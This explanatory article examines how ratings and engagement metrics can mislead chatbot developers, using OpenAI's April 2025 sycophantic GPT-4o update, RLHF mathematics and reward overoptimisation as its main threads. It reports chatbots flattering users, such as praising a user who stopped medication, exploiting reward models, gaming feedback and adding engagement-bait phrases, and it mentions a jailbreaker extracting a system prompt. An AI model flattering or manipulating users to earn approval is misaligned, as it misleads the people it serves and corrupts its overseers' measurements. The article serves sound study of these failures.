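# User feedback as a warning signal: how satisfaction and engagement metrics can hide long-term harm from chatbots

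## What signals do chatbot users give, and how are they used?

User feedback on a chatbot is anything a user does that the company running it can interpret as a judgement, such as giving a thumbs up, sending an irritated follow-up message or returning the next morning. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text in an enormous body of writing and then to give useful replies. Companies revise these models often, and they use feedback both to train new versions and to help judge whether a new version is better than the old one.

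Companies want to know whether their product helped people. Nobody can measure that directly, so companies measure something easier, called a proxy metric, and hope it rises and falls with the actual benefit. These proxies fall into three groups.

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, listed the feedback tools ChatGPT offered in May 2023: a thumbs up and a thumbs down for each response, a text box for comments, and, after a user asked for a second attempt, a question about whether it was better, worse or the same. They argue that such tools encourage quick, individual verdicts on performance and discourage discussion among users. A teacher who suspects that chatbots are hurting a whole class has no dedicated way to report it.

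Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement, sometimes wrongly, such as regenerating an answer or continuing the conversation. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign of an engaging response. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found something close to the opposite among software developers at Google, whose conversations ran to about ten turns when the tone was negative, six when it was positive and four when it was neutral. A user who keeps replying may therefore be enjoying a companion app or struggling with a coding tool. The meaning of feedback also depends on why people are using the chatbot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses two public chat collections, one from a site where people compare models and the other from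 people doing everyday tasks with a free chatbot. A complaint on the comparison site may be part of the user's test of the models.

Engagement metrics measure how many people use a product, how often and how much. Nie and colleagues define two. Breadth is the share of a test's periods (such as days) in which the average user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who were active at least once. Because depth excludes people who were never active, it can rise when a new version drives light users away.

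### Who leaves a rating

Chatbot users rarely rate responses. Nam and colleagues followed 372 developers for nine weeks and found that about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model used to classify the tone of the developers' messages detected a signal in about 8% of turns, mostly negative. Heart reactions on Meta's assistant are even rarer, at about one message in a thousand.

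A chatbot with millions of users gets a large sample even if only one in a thousand rates it, but raters select themselves, and more data does not correct that bias. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), people using an assistant for recipes and DIY jobs gave scores that clustered at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, which suggests that they mostly rated after a strong experience, good or bad. Surveys have a similar bias. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81.4% of the people who finished a questionnaire about chatbots used them daily, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with ChatGPT, but only 20 of the people who gave up had rated it.

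Because users choose whether to rate a conversation, approval rates can differ widely from actual satisfaction. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 conversations go well, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The company receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so a product that satisfies 80% of its users has an approval rate of 29%. If this bias stayed constant, the company could still track changes in satisfaction through changes in the approval rate. But if satisfied users begin to rate at 2%, perhaps because a designer moved the button, approval rises to 44% even though the conversations haven't changed.

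Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose raw ratings implied a quality of 34%, while the corrected estimate was 83%. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all traffic rather than its share of ratings. In simulations, it was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. That accuracy required the operator to know roughly how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating; without this information, the errors were 22 to 33 points. Because they define a good response as one that a person would rate satisfactory, even a perfect correction recovers only what every user would have said if asked, which leaves out anything the users did not know.

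Ratings are still useful. In the recipe and DIY study, three annotators who read the transcripts agreed well with one another (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly with the users (0.24). Part of that gap is surely noise, but users also know how the dish or project turned out. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives further evidence that feedback is useful. Language models repaired 9% to 32% more faulty answers when they had the user's feedback, but automated judges often preferred the repairs made without it.

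### From ratings to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people will rate a response. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the reward model gives each response a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Paid annotators have traditionally made the comparisons. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to single responses instead of pairs, so a reward model trained on them usually predicts the probability that a response will get a thumbs up.

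Then the chatbot practises. It writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Companies normally combine several rewards, so that the quantity they push up looks roughly like this:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The r's might stand for helpfulness, safety and user approval, and the w's are the weights that engineers choose for them. The last term is a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model it started from. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible responses. It is zero when they behave identically and grows as the trained model favours text that the reference model would seldom write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

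Engineers accept that drawback because a reward model learns from the kind of responses the chatbot already gives, and its scores become unreliable when the chatbot writes something very different. But the penalty only limits how far the chatbot moves from its reference model, whatever the direction, so a slight, consistent lean towards agreeing with the user is penalised very little. The reference can also move. Nie and colleagues, for example, used a running average of earlier checkpoints. If each new version uses its predecessor as the reference, a series of small permitted shifts can add up to a large one.

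### How an update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the full training process for the company's chatbot models. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that flattered users. Engineers start with a model that has learned only to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. They then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules for the model, and liked by users.

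The candidate then goes through several checks. Offline evaluations test it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts talk to it to look for faults that the tests miss, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests can block the launch. The last check is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. If the results are good, OpenAI releases the new version to everyone and keeps monitoring it in case it has to be withdrawn.

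A/B tests are credible because they assign users to versions at random. Both groups come from the same population in the same week, so a difference larger than chance must come from the version. Meta's social chatbot team typically gave each group 10% of traffic for seven days and reported the lift, the percentage by which the new version's average exceeded the old version's. But users still decide whether to rate the version they get, and a seven-day test cannot detect an effect that takes two months to appear.

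Companies therefore use thumbs ratings both to train chatbots and to evaluate them, which makes the ratings a weaker check. A high approval rate is ordinarily some evidence of quality, because good answers tend to please users. But training on approval reinforces whatever raises it, which includes warmer or more agreeable answers as well as better ones. Approval should therefore rise after such training whether or not the answers improved, so a company can learn little from the rise about whether they did.

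In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a single reward model at Meta both to predict whether a new version would please users and to train the chatbot to please them. A reward model used this way can't catch its own mistakes, and Han and colleagues advise pairing it with separate checks on matters such as factuality and safety. Live users in an A/B test are a better safeguard, since they can dislike something that the reward model wrongly scored highly. But they are in the same position as the earlier raters, so they will still miss whatever those raters could not notice.

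### When the numbers move

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The model may have changed, which is called behavioural drift. Or users may have changed, for instance by coming to trust AI more and bringing it more personal decisions. It is also possible that neither the model nor individual users changed, but different people began using Claude or leaving ratings. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around the release of two new models, which is consistent with drift but does not establish it, and Sharma and colleagues leave the cause open.

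A shift in the user mix can look very much like drift. In another invented example, a chatbot has 70% approval in coding and 90% in companionship. If companionship grows from a fifth of rated conversations to half, overall approval rises from 74% to 80%, even though the answers have not improved.

Each explanation needs its own test. Running the same prompts through the old and new versions shows whether the model has changed, since no live user takes part. Following the same people over time shows whether they have changed, provided there is a comparison group to rule out a change in the product. To detect a change in the mix of topics and types of user, the company has to break its figures down by both. Morandi and Viswanathan propose one alarm for a shift in the balance of topics and another for a shift in quality within a topic, though they have not yet tried either on real traffic. OpenAI's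 *Signals individual data* tracks use of personal ChatGPT accounts by region, self-reported age and typically masculine or feminine first names, up to September 2026. It describes the people who send messages, who may be quite different from the people who rate responses. The causes also affect one another. A user who has grown more trusting writes different messages, and an unchanged model answers them differently.

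### What a rating can register

Sycophancy is the fault most often linked to user ratings. It means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the cost of accuracy or sound advice. OpenAI said the sycophancy of its April 2025 model went beyond compliments to include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. An attentive reader can often spot it in a single reply.

Gradual harms don't show in any single response. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes longitudinal effects, which grow more pronounced, or only surface, as a person keeps using a chatbot. Its examples include loneliness, dependence, shifting beliefs and fading skills. It contrasts a user who mentions depressive thoughts in one session with a user whose mentions of them form a trend across many. A reviewer who saw only one of the second user's sessions could easily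 miss the trend. Similarly, a student might get a correct, clear solution to every homework problem and rightly give each one a thumbs up, but by spring be unable to solve a problem alone.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one response and reflects only what the user knew when giving it. Someone whose code fails immediately can report it. But as Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer and discover the error only after rating it. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and came back to say they regretted it. The researchers note that others may feel the same regret and never report it. Users who still believe a falsehood the chatbot confirmed don't know there is anything to report.

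## How did good metrics let a sycophantic ChatGPT update through?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well in offline tests, and users in an A/B test had liked it. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, gave an inside account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

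### The release and the reversal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* listed better decisions about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Complaints came right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more worrying reports. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

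OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. Willison, a software developer, compared the old and new prompts using copies from a jailbreaker, someone who tricks models into breaking their rules. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". In the new one, OpenAI told the model to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

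A company can rewrite a system prompt quickly, but the prompt affects responses less than training does. OpenAI therefore began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### What each check measured

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. The engineers kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested those with some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

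OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". None of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy, so their results were no evidence about it either way. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But nobody had turned the rule or the research into a test that a new version had to pass, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

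The safety tests had a similar gap, because a model could pass them all while praising an ordinary person's bad business plan. The tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users seeking help with something harmful. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

The A/B result is harder to explain, because the public noticed the flattery within two days. It may have been missed partly because approval figures record whether people like a version, but not why. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Averages can also hide a failure in one kind of conversation. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) raised the possibility that HH was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI admitted that it had not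 been focusing on how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If 5% of conversations involved such advice, a new version could handle them far worse and still win the overall comparison.

The people who complained may also have been unusual. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal users", and a vocal minority can hate a version that most people mildly prefer. Still, their complaints were more informative than a thumbs-down, which only adds to a count. Anyone who saw the soggy cereal reply could tell what was wrong with the model. OpenAI did not report whether the thumbs-down rate rose that weekend, so it is unclear whether the ratings alone would have exposed the problem.

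The A/B tests missed the fault and probably also made the problem worse, because OpenAI used them to choose among candidates. If some candidates flattered more than others, and users on average enjoyed it, the tests would have favoured a flattering one. Measuring return visits could have the same effect. OpenAI's testers found HH too eager to keep the conversation going, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important internal measure. OpenAI has not published results for the losing candidates, which would show how much this mattered.

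### The objection from expert testers

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before the launch and said it felt off. Published accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy; some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both could be true if the staff discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. Either way, people at OpenAI had noticed a problem that the metrics didn't show.

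OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few experts disliked it. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". Lambert is not surprised by the choice, because AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores and are uneasy about overruling them on instinct. He also rejects a suspicion shared by many people he knows in the field, that OpenAI made the model flatter users on purpose and backed down only when users objected. In his experience, the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about retention.

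Lambert may be right about the trainers, but the product team was tracking retention. A company that picks the candidate model users return to most often can end up with a flattering one without anyone intending it.

The testers were right about HH, but one case is weak evidence that expert impressions are generally reliable. The public knows about their objection because the launch went badly. If testers had also complained about earlier versions that turned out fine, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention it. Blocking every update that someone found odd would also block good ones, but OpenAI could have treated the complaint as a reason to run another test. The testers had described validation and over-the-top language. Running a few hundred prompts containing bad ideas through HH and its predecessor would have shown whether they were right.

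### How much did the thumbs-up reward contribute?

OpenAI had also used user ratings to train the April update, adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It considered the data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The existing primary reward had been "holding sycophancy in check". Training follows the combined score, so if the new reward raises the score of a flattering response that the primary reward penalizes, the overall penalty for flattery shrinks even though the primary reward is unchanged.

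Ratings from ChatGPT users are particularly prone to favoring flattery because users rate answers to their own prompts. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks this arrangement probably causes sycophancy. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant, unlike a paid annotator who reads it. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that ChatGPT learned to exploit it. OpenAI has confirmed that it used a reward based on these ratings, but it has not confirmed the rest of Lambert's account.

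In a post of 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. These included changes to memory and the use of fresher data, as well as the feedback reward. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. This account was more cautious than the company's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. People often retell the episode as a simple case of thumbs ratings making ChatGPT sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries come close to this, reporting that OpenAI's teams "discovered the culprit" when they found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

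The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI said that Sunday's change to the prompt removed much of the harm, but this does not show that the old prompt caused it, because an instruction to stop flattering people might help whatever the cause.

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the updated model was more sycophantic, and the company believes the two are connected. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the change came from the ratings. Training the same update with and without that reward would measure this directly, but OpenAI's posts do not report such an experiment. According to the posts, OpenAI had tried many of the adjustments separately before combining them, but separate tests can miss harm that appears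 only when the changes are made together.

### The rollback went to a version with the same fault

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. It was more balanced than HH but already sycophantic.

Altman acknowledged this while the fixes were under way, writing in a post quoted by Fortune that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Users had been complaining before HH reached them. On 22 April, two days before the rollout began, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported Reddit discussions with thousands of upvotes about a relentlessly cheerful ChatGPT that would not push back on even its users' worst ideas. Crouse traced the change to the 27 March update, which OpenAI had announced as more "intuitive, creative, and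 collaborative". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back only as far as GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, gives a rough idea of how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, compares it with the most recent GPT-4o. That was probably GG, since the release notes list only a small change to the system instructions after the rollback. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might provoke a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Reductions this large suggest that the rollback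 had left a good deal of sycophancy in place. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so a similar score is a weaker check of its progress.

An A/B test against the previous version can't detect a fault that both versions share. Suppose a fixed test gave the January model a sycophancy score of 10, the March model 14 and the April model 20. Comparing April with March would show a rise of 6 points. Going back to the March model would remove those 6 points and seem to fix the problem completely, but the model would still be 4 points worse than in January. If each update raised the score by less, the rise in each comparison might be too small to cause concern.

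OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o based on user preference for some time. When it released a new version in August 2024, it said that users tended to prefer the new version but that it could not yet specify how the responses differed. OpenAI has published no sycophancy scores for the earlier versions, so it is unknown how much GPT-4o's sycophancy had changed by March 2025. To detect this kind of drift, a company has to compare each new version with some older versions as well as the latest one.

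### What OpenAI changed

In its first post OpenAI said that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would miss the harm to anyone who goes on enjoying it. The second post contained more specific commitments:

- Problems of behaviour, including personality, could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good.
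- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the deployment process.
- Spot checks by experts would count for more, and some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had approved the April launch and what results a model needed to pass.

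There is some evidence that OpenAI has since changed its approach. In June 2025 it acted on a measure other than user approval when it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Two months later it measured GPT-5's sycophancy both on fixed prompts and in the responses that users in A/B tests received, which filled the gap that had let HH through. In October 2025 it added further evaluations to its baseline safety tests, including one for emotional reliance. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tester's objection has since stopped a launch, because the release notes do not list updates that never ship.

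Public reporting on sycophancy declined in 2026. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for ChatGPT's new default model, contain no sycophancy score. They cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance through long conversations with simulated users, which is a better way to find gradual problems than grading a single reply. But flattery can easily comply with OpenAI's policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *GPT 5.5* that the company's measures in this area check only for policy violations, when the important question is whether a response helps or harms the user.

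OpenAI still appears to track sycophancy internally. When it updated GPT-5.5 Instant later in May, research lead Michelle Pokras wrote on social media that the new version had improved on sycophancy, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reported. The official release note mentioned readability and a more natural style, but not sycophancy or any known limitations. A March 2026 note said that OpenAI had adjusted an earlier default model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of responses. Such phrases invite another message, so they could raise engagement without helping anyone. OpenAI did not explain how the model had learned them.

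In August 2026 OpenAI again had to weigh test results that disagreed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's default models, reports results from deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. In these tests, 96.7% of responses from the model in use since June complied with policy, compared with 90.1% from GPT-5.6 Sol, its replacement on paid plans. The decline was statistically significant, though the new model still scored higher than the version from May, at 85.2%. OpenAI released the new model, explaining that undesirable responses had not increased in its experiments with live users. It said, as it had in May, that it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

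This was a sounder basis for a launch than the one in April 2025, since OpenAI was counting bad responses instead of relying on user approval. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and a limited experiment may contain too few of them to reveal a real increase. OpenAI did not publish the number.

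## Why does optimising a feedback score change a model's behaviour?

If users rate flattery slightly above frankness, training a model on their ratings makes it flatter them more. The increase depends on the size of the rating gap and on how hard the company optimises for ratings.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as writing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, now called Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

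David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applied them to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a score is true quality plus noise, the top scorers are partly good and partly lucky, so they are worse than their scores suggest but still better than average. When quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, each extra point of score reflects, on average, half a point of extra quality.

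Extremal Goodhart happens when a pattern holds over the usual range but fails beyond it. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then pushes the chatbot to write answers so long that the extra words add nothing.

Causal Goodhart happens when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.

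In adversarial Goodhart, something actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. With user ratings, adversarial Goodhart would be feedback gaming, in which a chatbot earns good ratings by influencing or misleading the person who gives them.

### Why traits spread with the reward

When a company trains on a single reward r, with a penalty for leaving the starting model (here called the base model), the ideal solution has a simple form:

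new probability of a response = base probability × e^(βr) ÷ Z

Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. It is the reciprocal of the penalty strength (also written β) in the earlier formula for combined rewards, so a weaker penalty means a larger β here. When β is zero, the model's behaviour doesn't change. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

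In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula to work out what happens to any trait of the responses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let g be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's frequency in the trained model is

G(β) = Σ base × g × e^(βr) ÷ Σ base × e^(βr)

where both sums run over all possible responses and the bottom one is Z. Differentiating e^(βr) with respect to β multiplies it by r. The quotient rule then gives

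dG/dβ = mean(g × r) − mean(g) × mean(r) = Cov(g, r)

with the means taken over the responses of the model as trained so far. So as β grows, a trait becomes more common at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, which is positive when responses with the trait score above average. It makes no difference why they score above average, or whether the trait does the user any good.

For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the mean gap. Here p is the trait's current frequency, and the mean gap is the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of those without it.

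The same derivation works if g is the reward itself. The mean reward then rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance, which is never negative. So under ideal training, the average score goes up whatever happens to the rest of the chatbot's behaviour.

### A worked example

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the base model agrees with it in 30% of its responses and corrects it in the other 70%. Each agreeing response earns a reward of 0.6, and each correction earns 0.4. The company trains with β = 5.

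Agreeing responses have a total weight of 0.3 × e³, or about 6.03, and corrections have 0.7 × e², or about 5.17. The share of agreeing responses therefore rises from 30% to 6.03 ÷ 11.20, or about 54%. The mean reward rises from 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 to about 0.51.

| β | Responses that agree | Responses that are accurate | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0.51 |
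| 10 | 76% | 24% | 0.55 |
| 20 | 96% | 4% | 0.59 |

A company that watched only the reward would see steady improvement, while the share of accurate answers fell from 70% to 46% and then kept falling. Multiplying the initial covariance, 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042, by β = 5 gives an estimated rise in agreement of 21 percentage points. The actual rise is 24 points, because p(1 − p) grows as agreement approaches half of all responses.

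In the example, all agreeing responses earn the same reward. When rewards vary within each group, the group with the higher average is sure to become more common only if β is small. At larger values, a few very high rewards can outweigh the average, because each response is weighted by e^(βr). Suppose every agreeing response earns 1, while a correction earns 3 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Agreement has the higher average, and at β = 0.5 it is more common than in the base model, but by β = 1 it is less common. Similarly, a few agreeing responses with very high ratings could make agreement more common at large β even if corrections earn more on average. A company therefore cannot safely predict the result of heavy training from a light trial.

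### Where the gap comes from

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses to mixed pairs in the reward model's training data, where raters compare one response of each kind. Comparisons between two agreeing responses or two corrections can't create the gap because they don't measure how the two groups rank against each other. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the mean gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in a mixed pair.

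The 0.2 gap in the worked example corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 55% of the time. That slight preference would be enough to raise the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%.

A reward model can score agreement lower than correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons, because strong dislike of a few responses can outweigh mild liking for many. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is grovelling and wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons with corrections, but its average log-odds of winning is slightly negative, so its average score is lower.

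Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief themselves. Based on the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, but they did not test this. John Schulman has given a similar explanation of sycophancy in ChatGPT.

Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken view. They took factual questions from standard benchmarks and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses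 had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then had a different chatbot write N responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where corrections had scored higher. A chatbot fully trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

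So on most of these prompts, optimisation would have reduced sycophancy. The estimate of 30% to 40% is also rough, because the agreeing and correcting responses came from different system prompts, and the reward models may have been responding partly to differences in style. The best-of-N test used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose the winning responses. It shows that the gap carries over to another chatbot's responses, but not how ChatGPT's or Claude's users would rate them.

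### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. The paper proves that, of all the ways to stop the increase, this one changes the trained model least. In the worked example, λ is 0.2, which exactly equals the gap, and agreement stays at 30%.

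The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the base model had. It also requires a detector that can tell when the user is wrong and the response agrees with them. Without the first check, training would discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. The chatbot may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

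The correction also presents a commercial difficulty. In the worked example, the corrected model has a mean reward of 0.46, the same as before training, and the uncorrected one has 0.51. A company that chose between them by user approval would pick the uncorrected, sycophantic one.

### Overoptimisation

In the worked example, the reward model accurately predicts what raters prefer, and the problem is the preferences themselves. Real reward models also make mistakes about what raters prefer, and training reinforces behaviour that scores well because of those mistakes too. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but what it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse.

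Optimising a feedback score can make a rare bad answer common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the base model produces a poor answer only 2% of the time, but the reward model mistakenly scores it highest. Because the answer is so rare, the reward still tracks quality well across the base model's responses, and an ordinary accuracy check could miss the error. Under the formula above, if the other answers all score the same, the poor answer makes up half of all responses once β times its reward lead over them reaches about 3.9.

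Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters because human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised GPT-3 models against these smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while those from the large one rose and then fell.

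They fitted curves to the large model's score R, using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, as the measure of distance:

best-of-N: R = d(a − bd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early benefit, and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and beyond twice that distance the chatbot is worse than it was before optimisation. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The size of the chatbot had little effect on the position of the peak.

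Training a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. With a flawed reward, true quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

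More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a stand-in rater of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the real improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Their advice is to let K grow in step with log M, since training further than the data supports risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

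Companies can also collect new ratings as the chatbot changes and retrain the reward model on them. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that this slows overoptimisation but that each round brings a smaller gain.

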